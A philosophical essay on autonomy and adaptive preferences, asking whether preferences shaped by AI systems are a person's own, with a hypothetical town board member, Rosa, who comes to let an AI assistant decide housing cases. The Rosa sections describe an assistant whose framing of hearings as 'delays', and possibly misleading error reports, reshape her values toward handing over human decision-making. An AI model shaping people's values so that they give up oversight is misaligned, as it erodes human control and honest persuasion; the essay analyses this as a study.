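# Whether preferences formed under AI influence are one's own: procedural and historical theories of autonomy

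## What it means for a preference to be one's own

A person has personal autonomy, or self-government, when she acts on desires and values that are her own. Immanuel Kant used the word more narrowly, to mean imposing the moral law on oneself. In the broader modern sense, autonomy can concern any part of life, including a choice of career or a taste in music. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes autonomy, which concerns whether the desires that move a person are her own, from freedom, which concerns whether she can act on them, without obstacles and with the means to do so.

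A preference here is a standing disposition to favour one option or state of affairs over another, including desires and values. Someone can govern herself in general but fail to do so in one respect. Many smokers, for example, run their lives well but cannot stop smoking. So deciding whether one preference is a person's own does not settle whether she governs herself in general.

Parents, schools, friends and advertisers all shape people's preferences, and no one chooses her own starting point, so it is difficult to say which preferences are a person's own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), a theory of autonomy has to distinguish influences that take away a person's control over what she does from those that merely play a part in her governing herself. Philosophers agree on the clearest threats to autonomy, such as brainwashing and addiction,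 but disagree about why they are threats. A workable theory must also count most adults as autonomous, so it cannot disqualify a preference just because something outside the person influenced it.

### Consent, respect and political power

Much of ordinary morality depends on consent, which separates a gift from a theft. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, argues that consent has this power because autonomy is valuable. If a woman's agreement made no difference to what others could rightly do with her body or belongings, she would not be the author of those parts of her life. Yet some consent is suspect. A man who hands his wallet to a robber, even eagerly, has not given it away. Enoch also faults John Stuart Mill, who held that the state should not forcibly end Mormon polygamy because the women had entered it voluntarily. Whatever the right policy was, Mill treated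 their consent as decisive without asking what had shaped it.

Richard Pettigrew's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) describes a harder case, with no threat in it. A woman sincerely offers a guest an ornament from her shelf. She always wants other people to have what they would like, but she came to want this in a family that punished her whenever she sought anything for herself. She approves of her generosity when she thinks about it, and the preference is hardly objectionable. Pettigrew nonetheless thinks the guest does some wrong in taking the ornament, though less than if he had threatened her. Since neither force nor the content of the preference explains this wrong, the explanation has to lie in the history of the preference.

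Pettigrew holds that unjust pressure in a preference's history does not by itself undermine consent based on it. Holt, another of his characters, has never wanted children and agrees to have one only because society and a partner penalize refusal. Through years of close attention to the child, Holt comes to see parenthood differently and to value it. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew counts that consent as fully effective. Paying attention to something leaves people free to make up their own minds about it, while the threat of punishment leaves them very little freedom. A society that lets its members hear only one view leaves them that freedom but withholds other ways of thinking they could draw on. The judgment about Holt is less secure than the one about the ornament, since a parent who cannot give the child back has a strong motive to come to like being a parent. But the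 suggestion that the mechanism matters, and not just the presence of pressure, is useful.

Autonomy also explains why people object to paternalism, or interfering with someone against her will for her own good. Finding that a person's preference is not wholly her own does not settle whether others may override it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral and political autonomy points out that a person may be under heavy outside pressure and still have the basic ability to reflect and choose. Overruling her then shows her less respect than letting her make her own mistake, even if the intervention is justified.

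Many liberal theories of political legitimacy rely on the same idea. They hold that power is legitimate only if the people under it can accept it, and that their acceptance must be free, informed and authentic. The philosopher Bernard Williams made the idea more precise with his critical theory principle, which says that acceptance of a justification for power does not count if the coercive power in question produced that acceptance. *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2021) gives the example of a state that indoctrinates its citizens through schools and media and then cites their support, which makes the justification circular.

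*Critical Responsiveness* (Rossi 2024) applies a similar test to any hierarchy. The belief that "father knows best" is unreliable when a patriarchal family has instilled it, because the powerful have acted as judges in their own case. Rossi's objection is to the quality of the evidence, and it doesn't depend on a prior view about whether the family is unjust. Aytac, however, doubts that the principle is a good test of state legitimacy. Some citizens accept a state because its power over other people has become part of their identity. Their acceptance comes from that power, yet nobody has coerced or dominated them.

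### Three distinctions

Theories of autonomy usually include two sorts of condition, competence and authenticity. Competence covers the abilities a person needs to govern herself, such as reasoning, self-control and imagining alternatives. Authenticity requires that a preference be her own and not merely one she happens to have. Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, illustrates authenticity with Hanna and Peter, who can both think clearly and both feel driven to outdo everyone around them. When Peter considers how he came to be this way, the drive feels foreign to him and he would like to be rid of it. Hanna does not feel this way about hers. On the philosopher John Christman's account, which Baumann is explaining, Hanna's competitiveness is therefore her own and Peter's is not. A person can also have an authentic preference but lack the competence to act on it autonomously.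 A man who signs a lease while he has a high fever may have wanted to move for years, for his own reasons, and still be in no state to decide that evening.

The two conditions can also fail together. If Hanna's upbringing had left her unable to question her competitiveness, the fact that she didn't complain about it would be poor evidence that it was her own.

A second distinction concerns what a person prefers. On procedural theories, whether a preference is autonomous depends on how it is formed or held, whatever its content. On substantive theories, some contents, such as subservience, or some social positions are incompatible with autonomy. Suppose a woman enters a convent and vows obedience after years of thought, knowing well what else she could do. Her choice is autonomous on a procedural theory, but on a strong substantive theory a preference for subservience cannot be autonomous,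 however carefully she reached it. Marina Oshana, whose view Baumann contrasts with Christman's, holds that an autonomous person must actually have authority over the main matters of her life, even if she would be happy without it. Weaker substantive theories allow any content but require the woman to have a certain attitude to herself, such as self-respect.

Neutrality about content is attractive because it keeps theorists from declaring that religious people, or anyone whose life they would not choose, do not know their own minds. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* illustrates its drawback. A successful college student feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look", and spends a great deal of time and money on her hair and cosmetics. She has absorbed the fashion industry's standards so thoroughly that she uses them to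 judge her own desires, so the desires pass her scrutiny. Critics such as Paul Benson think that a theory which calls those desires her own overlooks how the industry's standards shaped her judgment.

Procedural theories can be structural or historical. On a structural theory, whether a preference is autonomous depends only on how the person's attitudes fit together now. The best known is Harry Frankfurt's, which is based on desires about one's own desires. On a historical theory, autonomy depends at least partly on how the preference came about. The woman with the ornament illustrates the difference. Her generosity fits with her approval of it and with everything else she values, so on a structural theory it is hers. On a historical theory, the punishments bear on whether it is hers.

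The standard objection to structural theories imagines a hypnotist who implants a complete and harmonious set of attitudes, approval included. The victim would pass the test, and most people think she should not. Historical theories avoid that result and take on a different burden, since they have to say which histories spoil a preference without condemning ordinary upbringing along with hypnosis. (The labels vary. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) puts Frankfurt under "structural" and Christman under "procedural", as if the terms were rivals. More often "procedural" is the wider term and covers both.)

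### Changed beliefs and changed preferences

If a commuter stops taking the bus because she hears that the route has closed, her belief has changed, but she still wants the quickest way to work. She will go back to the bus if she learns that the rumour is false. If she has simply come to enjoy driving, learning that the bus still runs won't change her choice. In most formal models of rational choice, preferences change only when beliefs do. *Preference Change*, by Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, proposes a model in which preferences can also change when an unforeseen possibility comes to light, or with no measurable change in belief.

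In practice, beliefs and preferences are hard to separate. Pettigrew's other main example is a patient who agrees to an operation that may kill him, because his illness will otherwise stop him working. Everything he has ever read or heard has taught him that only a productive life is worth living, and this belief about value has become a preference. Whether a false belief damages autonomy is also disputed. The common view in medical ethics is that it does, which is one reason doctors must inform their patients. Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that neither false belief nor ignorance makes a decision less autonomous.

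AI responses can change people's factual beliefs and their opinions. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 people rate factual claims and matters of opinion from 0 to 100 per cent before and after seeing an AI response. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed people's ratings most. Very confident responses also changed how strongly people held their beliefs, but made fewer people switch sides.

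Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, studied how talking to an AI affects people's values. Their 200 American participants wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas, then filled in a standard questionnaire about what matters to them. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, under a prompt that named no values and barred the model from recommending a decision. The others read a fixed set of AI-written considerations. Those who had the conversation gave personal interests more weight relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, which involved no AI. A shift that fades so quickly is not a change in a standing disposition, and the participants' lasting preferences may not have changed at all. But an official who consults such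 a system every day makes each decision while the effect is fresh, and a single session cannot show whether repetition would make the effect last.

A theory of autonomy cannot rest on the distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion, because that distinction already relies on the idea of authentic endorsement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as working without a person's full awareness or understanding, whereas in rational persuasion honest argument leads people to endorse their new beliefs "authentically". It adds that researchers disagree about where the line falls. The distinction also fits the experiment by Rahman and colleagues poorly, since people's priorities still changed even though the prompt ruled out advocacy.

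### Rosa and the housing board

In a hypothetical case, Rosa sits on a town housing board. An AI assistant at first drafts the board's decisions and later recommends them. After three years, Rosa is content for the system to decide and for the board merely to hear the result. She accepts reduced influence, meaning that she is content to have less say than before over decisions that affect her.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists loss of human agency and autonomy as a risk, which includes handing key decisions to AI systems. When this happens slowly across a whole society, some researchers call it gradual disempowerment. Rosa's case is small enough to examine closely. Is her acceptance autonomous, and which facts about its origin would change the answer?

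The story so far leaves those facts open. Rosa may have spent a winter comparing the system's recommendations with the board's old decisions and concluded that the system treated applicants more fairly. Or the drafts may have been so complete that she gradually lost the competence to judge a case herself. The assistant's summaries may have misled her about its error rate. Or they may have been accurate, but three years of reading them taught her to care more about speed and less about hearing applicants out. Perhaps the town had already decided to sideline the board, and she came to accept it. On a structural theory, none of this matters in itself, provided that her attitudes now fit together, while on a historical theory any of it might. A strong substantive theorist may object to the arrangement she has accepted, whichever story is true.

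Enoch distinguishes two senses of autonomy. A person has non-alienation when her own deep commitments determine how a matter goes, and sovereignty when she has the last word on it. Rosa could have non-alienation without sovereignty. If she cares above all about fair allocation and the system allocates fairly, the outcomes match her commitments, but she no longer decides them. Giving up the last word can itself be a sovereign choice, at least once, but her contentment does not show whether she can take it back.

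Whether Rosa's acceptance is her own doesn't depend on how well the system allocates houses. She might think carefully, hand over her say for her own reasons, and still be wrong because the system makes worse decisions than the board did. Her acceptance would then be autonomous but unwise. Or someone might have hypnotised her into contentment with a system that does decide better, in which case her acceptance would be imposed, even though it was sensible. Philosophers call this the difference between self-rule and right-rule. The system's track record is therefore relevant to whether Rosa's acceptance is her own only insofar as it helped lead her to accept the system.

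## The willing addict and approval of one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt set out his structural theory in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971, reprinted in Gary Watson's *Free Will*, 1982). Frankfurt thought that people, apparently unlike other animals, can want their own desires to be different. For example, a woman on a diet may want cake and also wish she did not want it.

### Three addicts

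A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something. Many first-order desires never lead to action because others are stronger. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that moves a person to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not have a first-order desire. A second-order volition is a narrower kind of second-order desire, in which a person wants a particular first-order desire to be her will.

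Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew how their craving feels. The doctor wants to want the drug but does not want to take it, and he might sensibly arrange beforehand that he can't get any. So he has a second-order desire but no second-order volition. A man who wants to concentrate on his work has a second-order volition if he also wants that desire to determine what he does, and he is disappointed if another desire moves him.

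Frankfurt then imagines three men with the same addiction. The physiological cause is the same in each, and none of them can resist the craving.

The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to beat it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he wants the desire to refrain to be the one he acts on. By siding with that desire, he makes it more truly his own and withdraws from the other, so he can sincerely say that the force driving him to the drug is not his own.

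The wanton addict has no second-order volitions. Frankfurt uses "wanton" for any creature that does not care which of its desires moves it, including animals and very young children. A wanton may still be able to reason, and this addict may plan carefully how to get the drug. He may also feel some desire to refrain, but he never considers which desire he would like to act on, so he does not care which one prevails.

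The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade. Frankfurt denies that the addict's will is free, because he would crave and take the drug whatever he thought about it. Yet Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug freely and of his own free will. The craving moves him because he is addicted, but also because he wants it to, so he may be morally responsible for taking the drug.

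Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, points out that Frankfurt uses two ideas of freedom here. One requires that the person could have had a different will. The willing addict is free only in the weaker sense, which requires just that she has the will she wants. According to Rostbøll, Frankfurt's later work relies on this weaker idea, which would count a person's contentment as free even if circumstances were bound to make her content whatever she thought.

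Frankfurt allows a person to form a second-order volition on any grounds, even capriciously and without considering morality or what is at stake. His theory therefore gives no reason to object to a life spent taking drugs, provided that the addict wants to be moved by the desire for them.

### Procedural independence

Frankfurt was writing about free will and responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, later writers adopted his account as a model of autonomy. Gerald Dworkin's version has been the most influential. In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Dworkin (1981) holds that a person is autonomous only when she identifies with the influences that motivate her and makes them part of herself.

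Dworkin also requires that the identification itself have what he calls procedural independence, meaning that it must not result from influences that make it "in some way alien to the individual" (quoted in Christman, *Constructing the Inner Citadel*). Applying this condition means separating influences that subvert a person's ability to reflect and criticise from those that improve it. A teacher and a hypnotist can both change what someone approves of, but the condition is supposed to allow only the teacher's influence.

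Christman distinguishes two meanings of identifying with a desire and finds a problem with each. Identifying may mean acknowledging that the desire is part of oneself. But a man can acknowledge a bad temper that he never chose and cannot change, so acknowledging it shows little about whether he governs himself. If identifying means approving, then no desire that a person disapproves of is autonomous, and to be fully autonomous she would have to be perfect in her own eyes. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy: Philosophy and Literature*, suggests an intermediate view, that a person need only be willing to count the motive as part of who she is, perhaps ruefully, without being torn apart by the conflict.

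Dworkin later dropped the requirement that a person identify with her desires and required instead the capacity to ask whether she does. One of his reasons, as Vice reports, was that brainwashing attacks the ability to approve or reject desires rather than a particular approval. Another was that people go back and forth about their own habits, and it would be odd if their autonomy came and went each time. Vice replies that a capacity a person never uses gives her no control over her life. Under Dworkin's earlier view, Rosa has to have some attitude to her contentment, while under the later one she only has to be still able to question it.

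### Who approves the approval?

Frankfurt's theory faces a regress objection. If a desire becomes a person's own because she approves of it, then presumably the approval has to be her own too. But on Frankfurt's theory the approval is itself a desire, of the second order. If it also needs approval, she must have a third-order desire, then a fourth, and so on without end. If it does not, it is hard to see why the first desire needed approval.

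Frankfurt anticipated the objection that each desire needs approval from a higher one, leading to an infinite regress. He thought that a person who refused to identify with any desire until she had consulted the next level up would eventually destroy herself as a person, but that she could stop without stopping arbitrarily. When someone commits himself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels. If a man wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to work, and is asked whether he also wants to want that, he can properly answer that the question does not arise.

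Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, rejected this answer as arbitrary. As he read it, a decisive commitment amounts to a refusal to continue to higher orders of desire. His deeper complaint was that second-order volitions are only desires. Adding them to a conflict between desires just adds more competing desires, and being second-order gives them no special authority to settle it. A person could be a wanton about her second-order volitions, not caring which of them prevailed.

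Frankfurt came to agree that a desire does not gain authority just by being of a higher order. In a 1987 paper, which Rostbøll describes at length, Frankfurt compared commitment to a desire with checking a sum. Someone who adds up a column of figures and checks the total can stop, without being arbitrary, once she has no doubt left and believes that any further accurate check would give the same answer. Similarly, a person makes a desire fully her own when she decides on it without reservation and expects further reflection to confirm her decision.

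This meets the charge of arbitrariness reasonably well, since people have good grounds for ending an inquiry, but it gives less assurance that their answer is right. If the woman learned a faulty rule for carrying digits, every check will confirm the same wrong total, and she will be as confident as if it were correct.

Rostbøll raises a different difficulty, that people make decisions they are not satisfied with. In a 1992 paper, Frankfurt addressed this difficulty by replacing decision with satisfaction. A person is wholehearted when her higher-order attitudes do not conflict and she is satisfied with them, meaning that she has no interest in changing them. Satisfaction is not a further desire or judgment that would itself need approval, so the regress ends.

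Rostbøll objects that satisfaction may be something that merely happens to a person, which would make her much like the wanton, who also takes his desires as they come. That overstates the likeness, because the satisfied person, unlike the wanton, has views about her desires. But Rostbøll is right that we would want to know how she came to be satisfied, and in particular whether she is satisfied only because she could not have been otherwise. This matters especially for acceptance of reduced influence, because such acceptance largely consists in having no interest in changing an arrangement. If having no interest in change also makes an attitude a person's own, then being content is almost enough to make her contentment count as her own.

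### Values in place of higher-order desires

Watson proposed replacing the hierarchy of desires with a distinction between desiring something and valuing it. A mother may feel a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, and a losing squash player may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Neither places any value on the act, not even a small value outweighed by other considerations.

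Watson defines a person's values as the principles and ends that she would, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, put forward as defining a good and defensible life. These values form her valuational system, which together with her factual beliefs yields judgments about the best thing to do. Her motivational system is whatever actually moves her to act. She is free to the extent that she can act on her values. The unwilling addict is unfree because his craving moves him regardless of what he judges best.

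On this account the regress does not arise. People deciding what to do usually begin by asking which course of action is worth taking, not by choosing among their desires. Someone who judges that she should visit a friend in hospital will no doubt also want her desire to go to beat her desire to stay at home, but that second-order volition follows from the judgment and adds no authority to it. Values also have a special standing because a person can reject some of them only from the standpoint of others, and if she gave up all of them at once she would have no standpoint left.

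Watson's distinction also handles some effects of upbringing. A man raised to think divorce is always wrong may still feel averse to it when he no longer sees any justification for staying married. Watson classes this aversion as a desire, because the man's current judgment does not support it. But if his upbringing also formed his current judgment, the judgment and the aversion will agree, and Watson's test will not reveal a problem.

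Reflecting in a cool moment has the same limit. Watson notes that a strong desire, or alcohol, can affect what a person thinks worthwhile while it lasts, and that she may regret this afterwards. Waiting a little might screen out the short-lived shift in priorities that Rahman and colleagues found, but a change that had built up over three years would still be there after she had cooled down.

### Implanted approval

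In his introduction to the 1982 collection, Watson asks whether the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* might have effective second-order volitions. The state has conditioned them to want the lives they have and to be glad that they want them. Frankfurt's theory explains what is wrong with compulsion, where a person acts on a desire she rejects, but not what is wrong with indoctrination, where she approves of the desire. Watson adds in a footnote that this objection applies equally to his own theory.

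Christman uses the case of the hypnotist to argue against Frankfurt's idea of decisive commitment. If the hypnotist also instructs his victim to keep approving of the implanted desire even if she learns about the hypnosis, her commitment is fully decisive. Either she is not autonomous, and decisive approval is not enough for autonomy, or she is autonomous despite obvious manipulation. The second answer implies that autonomous desires can rest on approval that is not itself autonomous, which Christman finds implausible.

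Frankfurt was willing to accept something like the second answer. In his 1971 essay, he says that one agent can coherently be responsible for another's having a free will. In a footnote, he supposes that someone deliberately made the willing addict an addict. He says that both people may then be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, so the other person's role need not excuse the addict. He compares them to two people who, unaware of each other, flick two switches at the same moment, when either switch would have turned on the light.

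This is defensible as a claim about responsibility, since a thief who steals wholeheartedly does not obviously escape blame just because someone else deliberately made him that way. It is harder to defend as a claim about consent. If a person's approval permits others to do things to her, then someone who manufactured her approval would be giving himself permission, and it is hard to believe that he could. Bernard Williams's critical theory principle was meant to exclude this circularity.

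Dworkin can say that hypnosis violates procedural independence. *Disputing Autonomy* treats his theory and Frankfurt's as two different responses to the regress. The philosopher Irving Thalberg objected that Dworkin's response restarts the regress, because if the approval must itself be autonomous, it needs a further approval. That would follow if procedural independence meant one more layer of approval. But it can be a condition on how an influence affected the person's critical faculties, and whether that condition is met doesn't depend on anyone's endorsement. Dworkin must then explain which influences meet the condition, a question raised by Alfred Mele's example of two colleagues with the same values, one of whom was brainwashed.

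### Endorsing a desire one thinks unreasonable

Killmister argues in *The Woody Allen Puzzle* that approval comes in two kinds, whereas the discussion so far has treated it as a single attitude that is either present or absent. The title refers to the characters Woody Allen plays in his films, who know that their anxieties are unjustified but still treat them as reasons to live as they do.

Killmister's main example is Sally, who is afraid of flying. Sally knows that planes are safer than the car she happily drives every day, and she thinks her fear is irrational. When she plans a holiday, she acts on the fear and goes by car. She may do this only to spare herself distress, as an addict may take a drug only to stop the craving. Or she may regard the fear as part of who she is and feel that overriding it would be untrue to herself, even though it fails her own standards. Killmister calls this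 second case authentic alienation.

One kind of endorsement is to regard an attitude as reasonable, judging that it meets whatever standard one thinks relevant, such as whether a feared thing is dangerous or whether an angry feeling is morally decent. The other kind is to treat the attitude as a reason for action, something that justifies what one does and doesn't merely cause it. Sally treats her fear as a reason for action but doesn't regard it as reasonable. Frankfurt's test requires only that she want to act on her fear, so she passes it without qualification.

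In Killmister's view, Michael Bratman's and David Velleman's revisions of Frankfurt's theory handle Sally's case no better. Bratman and Velleman noticed that a person may approve of her desires out of depression or boredom, so they required her to treat a desire as a reason for acting. But Sally also meets this requirement, because she takes her fear as a guide to how she should live.

The distinction also separates two kinds of unwilling addict. One may find the drug desirable but think his health and job matter far more. The other also thinks the desire itself is unreasonable. Killmister calls this second addict doubly unwilling and counts him as less autonomous, because he acts on a desire he has rejected in both ways.

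Killmister argues that an unreasonable feeling can make a person less autonomous even if she doesn't act on it. Self-government, on this view, includes governing what one is like, so an attitude that persists against her own standards is a failure by her own rules. Many attitudes do persist this way. Visitors to one science exhibition could drink from a fountain fitted in a clean, unused toilet bowl, and they still felt disgust even as they acknowledged that there was nothing disgusting about it. It seems harsh to call them less autonomous for that. Killmister leaves open whether someone who feels an unreasonable desire and refuses to act on it is more or less autonomous than someone who embraces it, as Sally does her fear. The two kinds of endorsement are distinct either way.

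Rosa could be in Sally's position. She might think her contentment is mostly tiredness, and that a tired board member should resign rather than let things slide. She might also see the relief of no longer sitting through hearings as a good reason to leave the decisions to the system. If asked whether she approves of her contentment, she could truthfully answer yes or no. Anyone who wanted to write endorsement into an AI system as a formal constraint would have to specify which answer counts.

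### Two versions of Rosa

Rosa's first-order desire is to let the system decide housing cases. She has the relevant second-order volition if she wants that desire to determine how she votes when the board discusses its own role. The theories give different results depending on how far the system's influence reached.

Suppose first that the system's influence changed only Rosa's first-order desire. The drafts were quick and well written, checking them was dull, and after three years she would rather leave the cases alone. Her idea of what a housing board is for is the same as before the system arrived. She believes that anyone refused a home should have been heard by a person who could have decided otherwise.

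When she considers her new preference in this light, it may dismay her. If she then goes on waving cases through, she is rather like the unwilling addict, acting on a desire she rejects. Or she may reflect that applicants never got much of a hearing under the old board, and that she has always cared more about their getting a fair answer before winter. In that case she approves of the preference, and it is hers. Frankfurt's test works well here because it can give either result, depending on standards of hers that the system did not influence.

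Now suppose that the system shaped those standards too. Its weekly summaries reported how many cases the board had closed and how long families had waited, and listed hearings under "delays". All of it was accurate. Rosa gradually came to think that a good board is a fast one, and she now regards her old insistence on hearings as a kind of vanity. By these standards, her contentment is admirable. She wants to be moved by it, has no reservations, and has no interest in changing her mind.

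Rosa passes a purely structural test because she has both the first-order desire and the second-order volition, and they agree. If she reviews the matter again, she will get the same result because she will use the same standards, like the woman who checks her sum with a faulty rule. She also passes Watson's test, since speed is what she would defend in a cool moment, and she has both of Killmister's kinds of endorsement. None of these tests compares her standards with anything outside her present attitudes, so none can detect that the system's summaries helped to produce those standards. Killmister recognises the general problem and, for people who have been indoctrinated or deceived, requires that their endorsement would survive fuller knowledge. But that requirement goes beyond how their attitudes fit together now, and how much knowledge is enough would depend on Rosa's own views about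 evidence.

A defender of the structural test can answer that Rosa's earlier standards were also influenced by others, perhaps by the board's first chairman, who favored hearings. That is a good reason not to disqualify her approval merely because the system influenced it, but it does not show that all influences are alike.

Unlike the structural test, Dworkin's condition makes history relevant, because it depends on whether the summaries subverted Rosa's ability to reflect or improved it. But his formula does not settle which they did. The summaries contained no falsehoods or threats, and Rosa could have asked for the old case files at any time. In these respects their influence resembles a persuasive colleague's. However, nobody ever argued to her that speed matters more than being heard. The label "delays" presupposed it every week, and she may never have noticed that there was anything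 to decide.

Dworkin's later version requires only that Rosa be able to ask whether she identifies with her motives. She would probably meet that requirement, unless the summaries had left her unable to see a hearing as anything but lost time. The earlier version needs a standard for telling better reflection from worse, and Rosa cannot supply one without using the judgment in dispute. If asked whether three years with the system had damaged or improved her critical faculties, she would say it had improved them.

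## The fox and the grapes, or wanting less because less is available

So far Rosa has kept her vote, but the system's work has made her less keen to use it. Suppose instead that the town council takes her vote away and she then stops wanting it. A preference that changes because of which options are available is an adaptive preference. The social theorist Jon Elster coined the term in *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016) and held that such preferences are not autonomous. Philosophers still disagree about whether he was right and, if so, why.

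### The fable

Elster begins with La Fontaine's version of the fable. A fox almost dying of hunger sees ripe grapes high on a trellis. He would gladly eat them, but he can't reach them, so he says they are too green and fit only for louts. La Fontaine ends by asking whether this wasn't better than complaining.

Elster uses the fox to raise a problem for utilitarianism, which judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. Because the fox thinks the grapes are sour, a utilitarian would conclude that he loses no welfare by going without them. But he thinks they are sour only because he was sure he would never get them, so it is hard to justify withholding them on the grounds that he doesn't want them.

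In *The Market and the Forum* (1986), Elster uses the same argument against social choice theory, the formal study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. The theory assumes that the available options do not cause people's preferences. The fox is a counterexample, and so is anyone who wants a thing because it is forbidden, a preference Elster calls counter-adaptive. Respecting a counter-adaptive preference has little point, because a person who wants something only because she can't have it will stop wanting it once she gets it.

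The fox wants the grapes, finds that he can't have them, and then comes to rate them lower without deciding to or noticing. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) says that Elster describes this as a retroactive change in the weight a person gives to the options' various attributes. Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, thinks it comes from a habit of dwelling on the defects of things one can't have. The person works up a dislike of the thing, while the original desire survives underneath. This would explain why, in Elster's examples, the dislike is often stronger than peace of mind requires, and why it disappears so fast. A clerk who has spent months sneering at a promotion may accept it within the hour if her manager offers it.

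Many apparent cases of adaptive preference are not genuine. Enoch imagines a teenager whose first choice of career is composer, followed by philosopher and then lawyer. When she learns that she will never compose great music, she studies philosophy. Her preference for philosophy over law hasn't changed, so it isn't adaptive. She has an adaptive preference only if she comes to prefer philosophy to composing even supposing she had the talent to compose. An option's drawbacks are also distinct from its feasibility. If the fox could reach the grapes only by a dangerous climb, he might sensibly leave them alone and still think them sweet.

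Rosa may therefore skip the board's meetings, now that the board can only hear results, without her preferences having adapted. She may prefer an evening at home to a pointless meeting. Enoch adds that choosing the best of the remaining options is not consent to losing the others, so the council could not cite her absence as agreement to its decision.

Contentment doesn't show that a preference has adapted. Enoch mentions research on people with permanent colostomies, who are happier than they had expected to be and happier than patients with temporary ones, but would still rather not have a colostomy. Rosa could be just as content without her vote and still prefer to have it. Her preference has adapted only if she would no longer want the vote even if she could get it back.

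### Planning, learning and new information

Elster uses the term "adaptive preference" only for preference changes that happen without the person's awareness. When someone deliberately trains herself to stop wanting what she can't have, as the Stoics recommended, he calls it character planning. His chapter opens with S.-C. Kolm's remark that the fox would have been a good Buddhist if he had seen through his desire instead of deceiving himself about the grapes. Elster accepts that character planning can be autonomous, and he respects the old doctrine that freedom includes an ability to "accept and embrace the inevitable".

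Breakey doubts that the line is so sharp. People try to get rid of a desire by telling themselves to grow up, or by burning photographs of a former lover. This takes more thought than the fox's change of mind, but much less than a Stoic's. Breakey groups such cases with the Stoic's under the name Hellenistic adaptation, in which a person loses a desire because having it in her situation makes her unhappy. She may do this half-consciously, but unlike the fox she doesn't have to believe anything false about what she has given up. Much of this is harmless. For example, children who wish they could fly are better off outgrowing the wish.

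However, Breakey observes that people don't adapt to every loss. When they are powerless in most areas of their lives, they tend to become resigned, meaning they still want things but stop treating their wants as reasons for anyone to act. He takes this as a hint that some control over one's life is a need, which people cannot adjust away as they can a taste for grapes. The loss of one committee vote hardly makes someone that powerless. But an observer could easily mistake resignation for acceptance, since a resigned person doesn't complain either.

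Learning from experience is also different. Someone may take up an activity because nothing else is available and then discover what is good about it, as Pettigrew's Holt did with parenthood. She keeps what she has learned when her options widen, whereas the fox would probably eat the grapes if he could reach them. Reversibility is therefore a useful but rough test, since a habit can also outlast the circumstances that produced it.

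New information can also change a preference. If the fox had tasted a fallen grape and found it sour, nobody would think his new preference suspicious. In the fable he also comes to believe that the grapes are sour, but as Enoch points out, being unable to reach grapes is no evidence about how they taste. At most it gives the fox a reason to hope that they are sour. So a preference can still be suspect when it is based on a new belief, because losing the option may have produced the belief as well.

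### What is wrong with the fox's preference

Elster's explanation of why adaptive preferences lack autonomy is thin, and in the 1986 essay he admits that he can't give a positive account of autonomous preferences. He compares autonomy in desires to good judgment in beliefs, the ability to weigh scattered evidence without giving any of it undue importance. He suggests that preferences are autonomous when irrelevant causes have not shaped them, but calls this "a singularly unhelpful explanation". His examples of such causes include adaptation, conformity, the urge to be different and an unreasonable resistance to novelty. In each case, he says, the source of the change lies outside the person. But a good teacher is also outside the person, and Elster does not want to condemn what people learn from argument.

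Ben Colburn agrees with Elster that adaptation undermines autonomy, but finds Elster's explanation inadequate. Colburn argues that adaptation works by covert influence, meaning an influence whose explanation must remain hidden from the person. The fox could hardly go on finding the grapes sour if he told himself that he does so only because he can't reach them. If a preference depends on his not knowing why he has it, he has not decided on it for himself, and Colburn takes deciding for oneself to be central to autonomy. A character planner knows why her desires are changing, so Colburn can explain why her deliberate adjustment may be autonomous when the fox's adaptation is not.

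Colburn's condition concerns only influences that have to stay hidden, not every influence a person is unaware of. A woman may love the sea because of a childhood holiday she has forgotten, but if her sister reminds her of it, she will probably love the sea as much as before. The condition is therefore narrower than the view that adaptive preferences are suspect because they form subconsciously. Enoch objects to that view on the grounds that people are unaware of the causes of most of their preferences.

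Other philosophers find fault with the fox's reasoning. Luc Bovens's *Sour Grapes and Character Planning* (1992) argues that character planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences and that sour grapes does not. If the fox still likes other ripe fruit, his dislike of these ripe grapes doesn't fit with the rest of his tastes. Someone who had trained herself out of a sweet tooth would have no such mismatch.

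*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* responds to Dale Dorsey, who calls adaptive preferences a red herring because, whenever one is objectionable, something other than the adaptation explains why. The paper argues that some adaptive preferences involve a distinctive mistake, in which a person changes the content of the reasons behind her preference, or their ranking, merely because an option is no longer available. Suppose a driver ranks fuel efficiency above a handsome interior because she has a long commute. If the efficient car sells out, she may reasonably buy the handsome one, but her commute is as long as ever, so the sellout gives her no reason to decide that fuel efficiency never mattered much.

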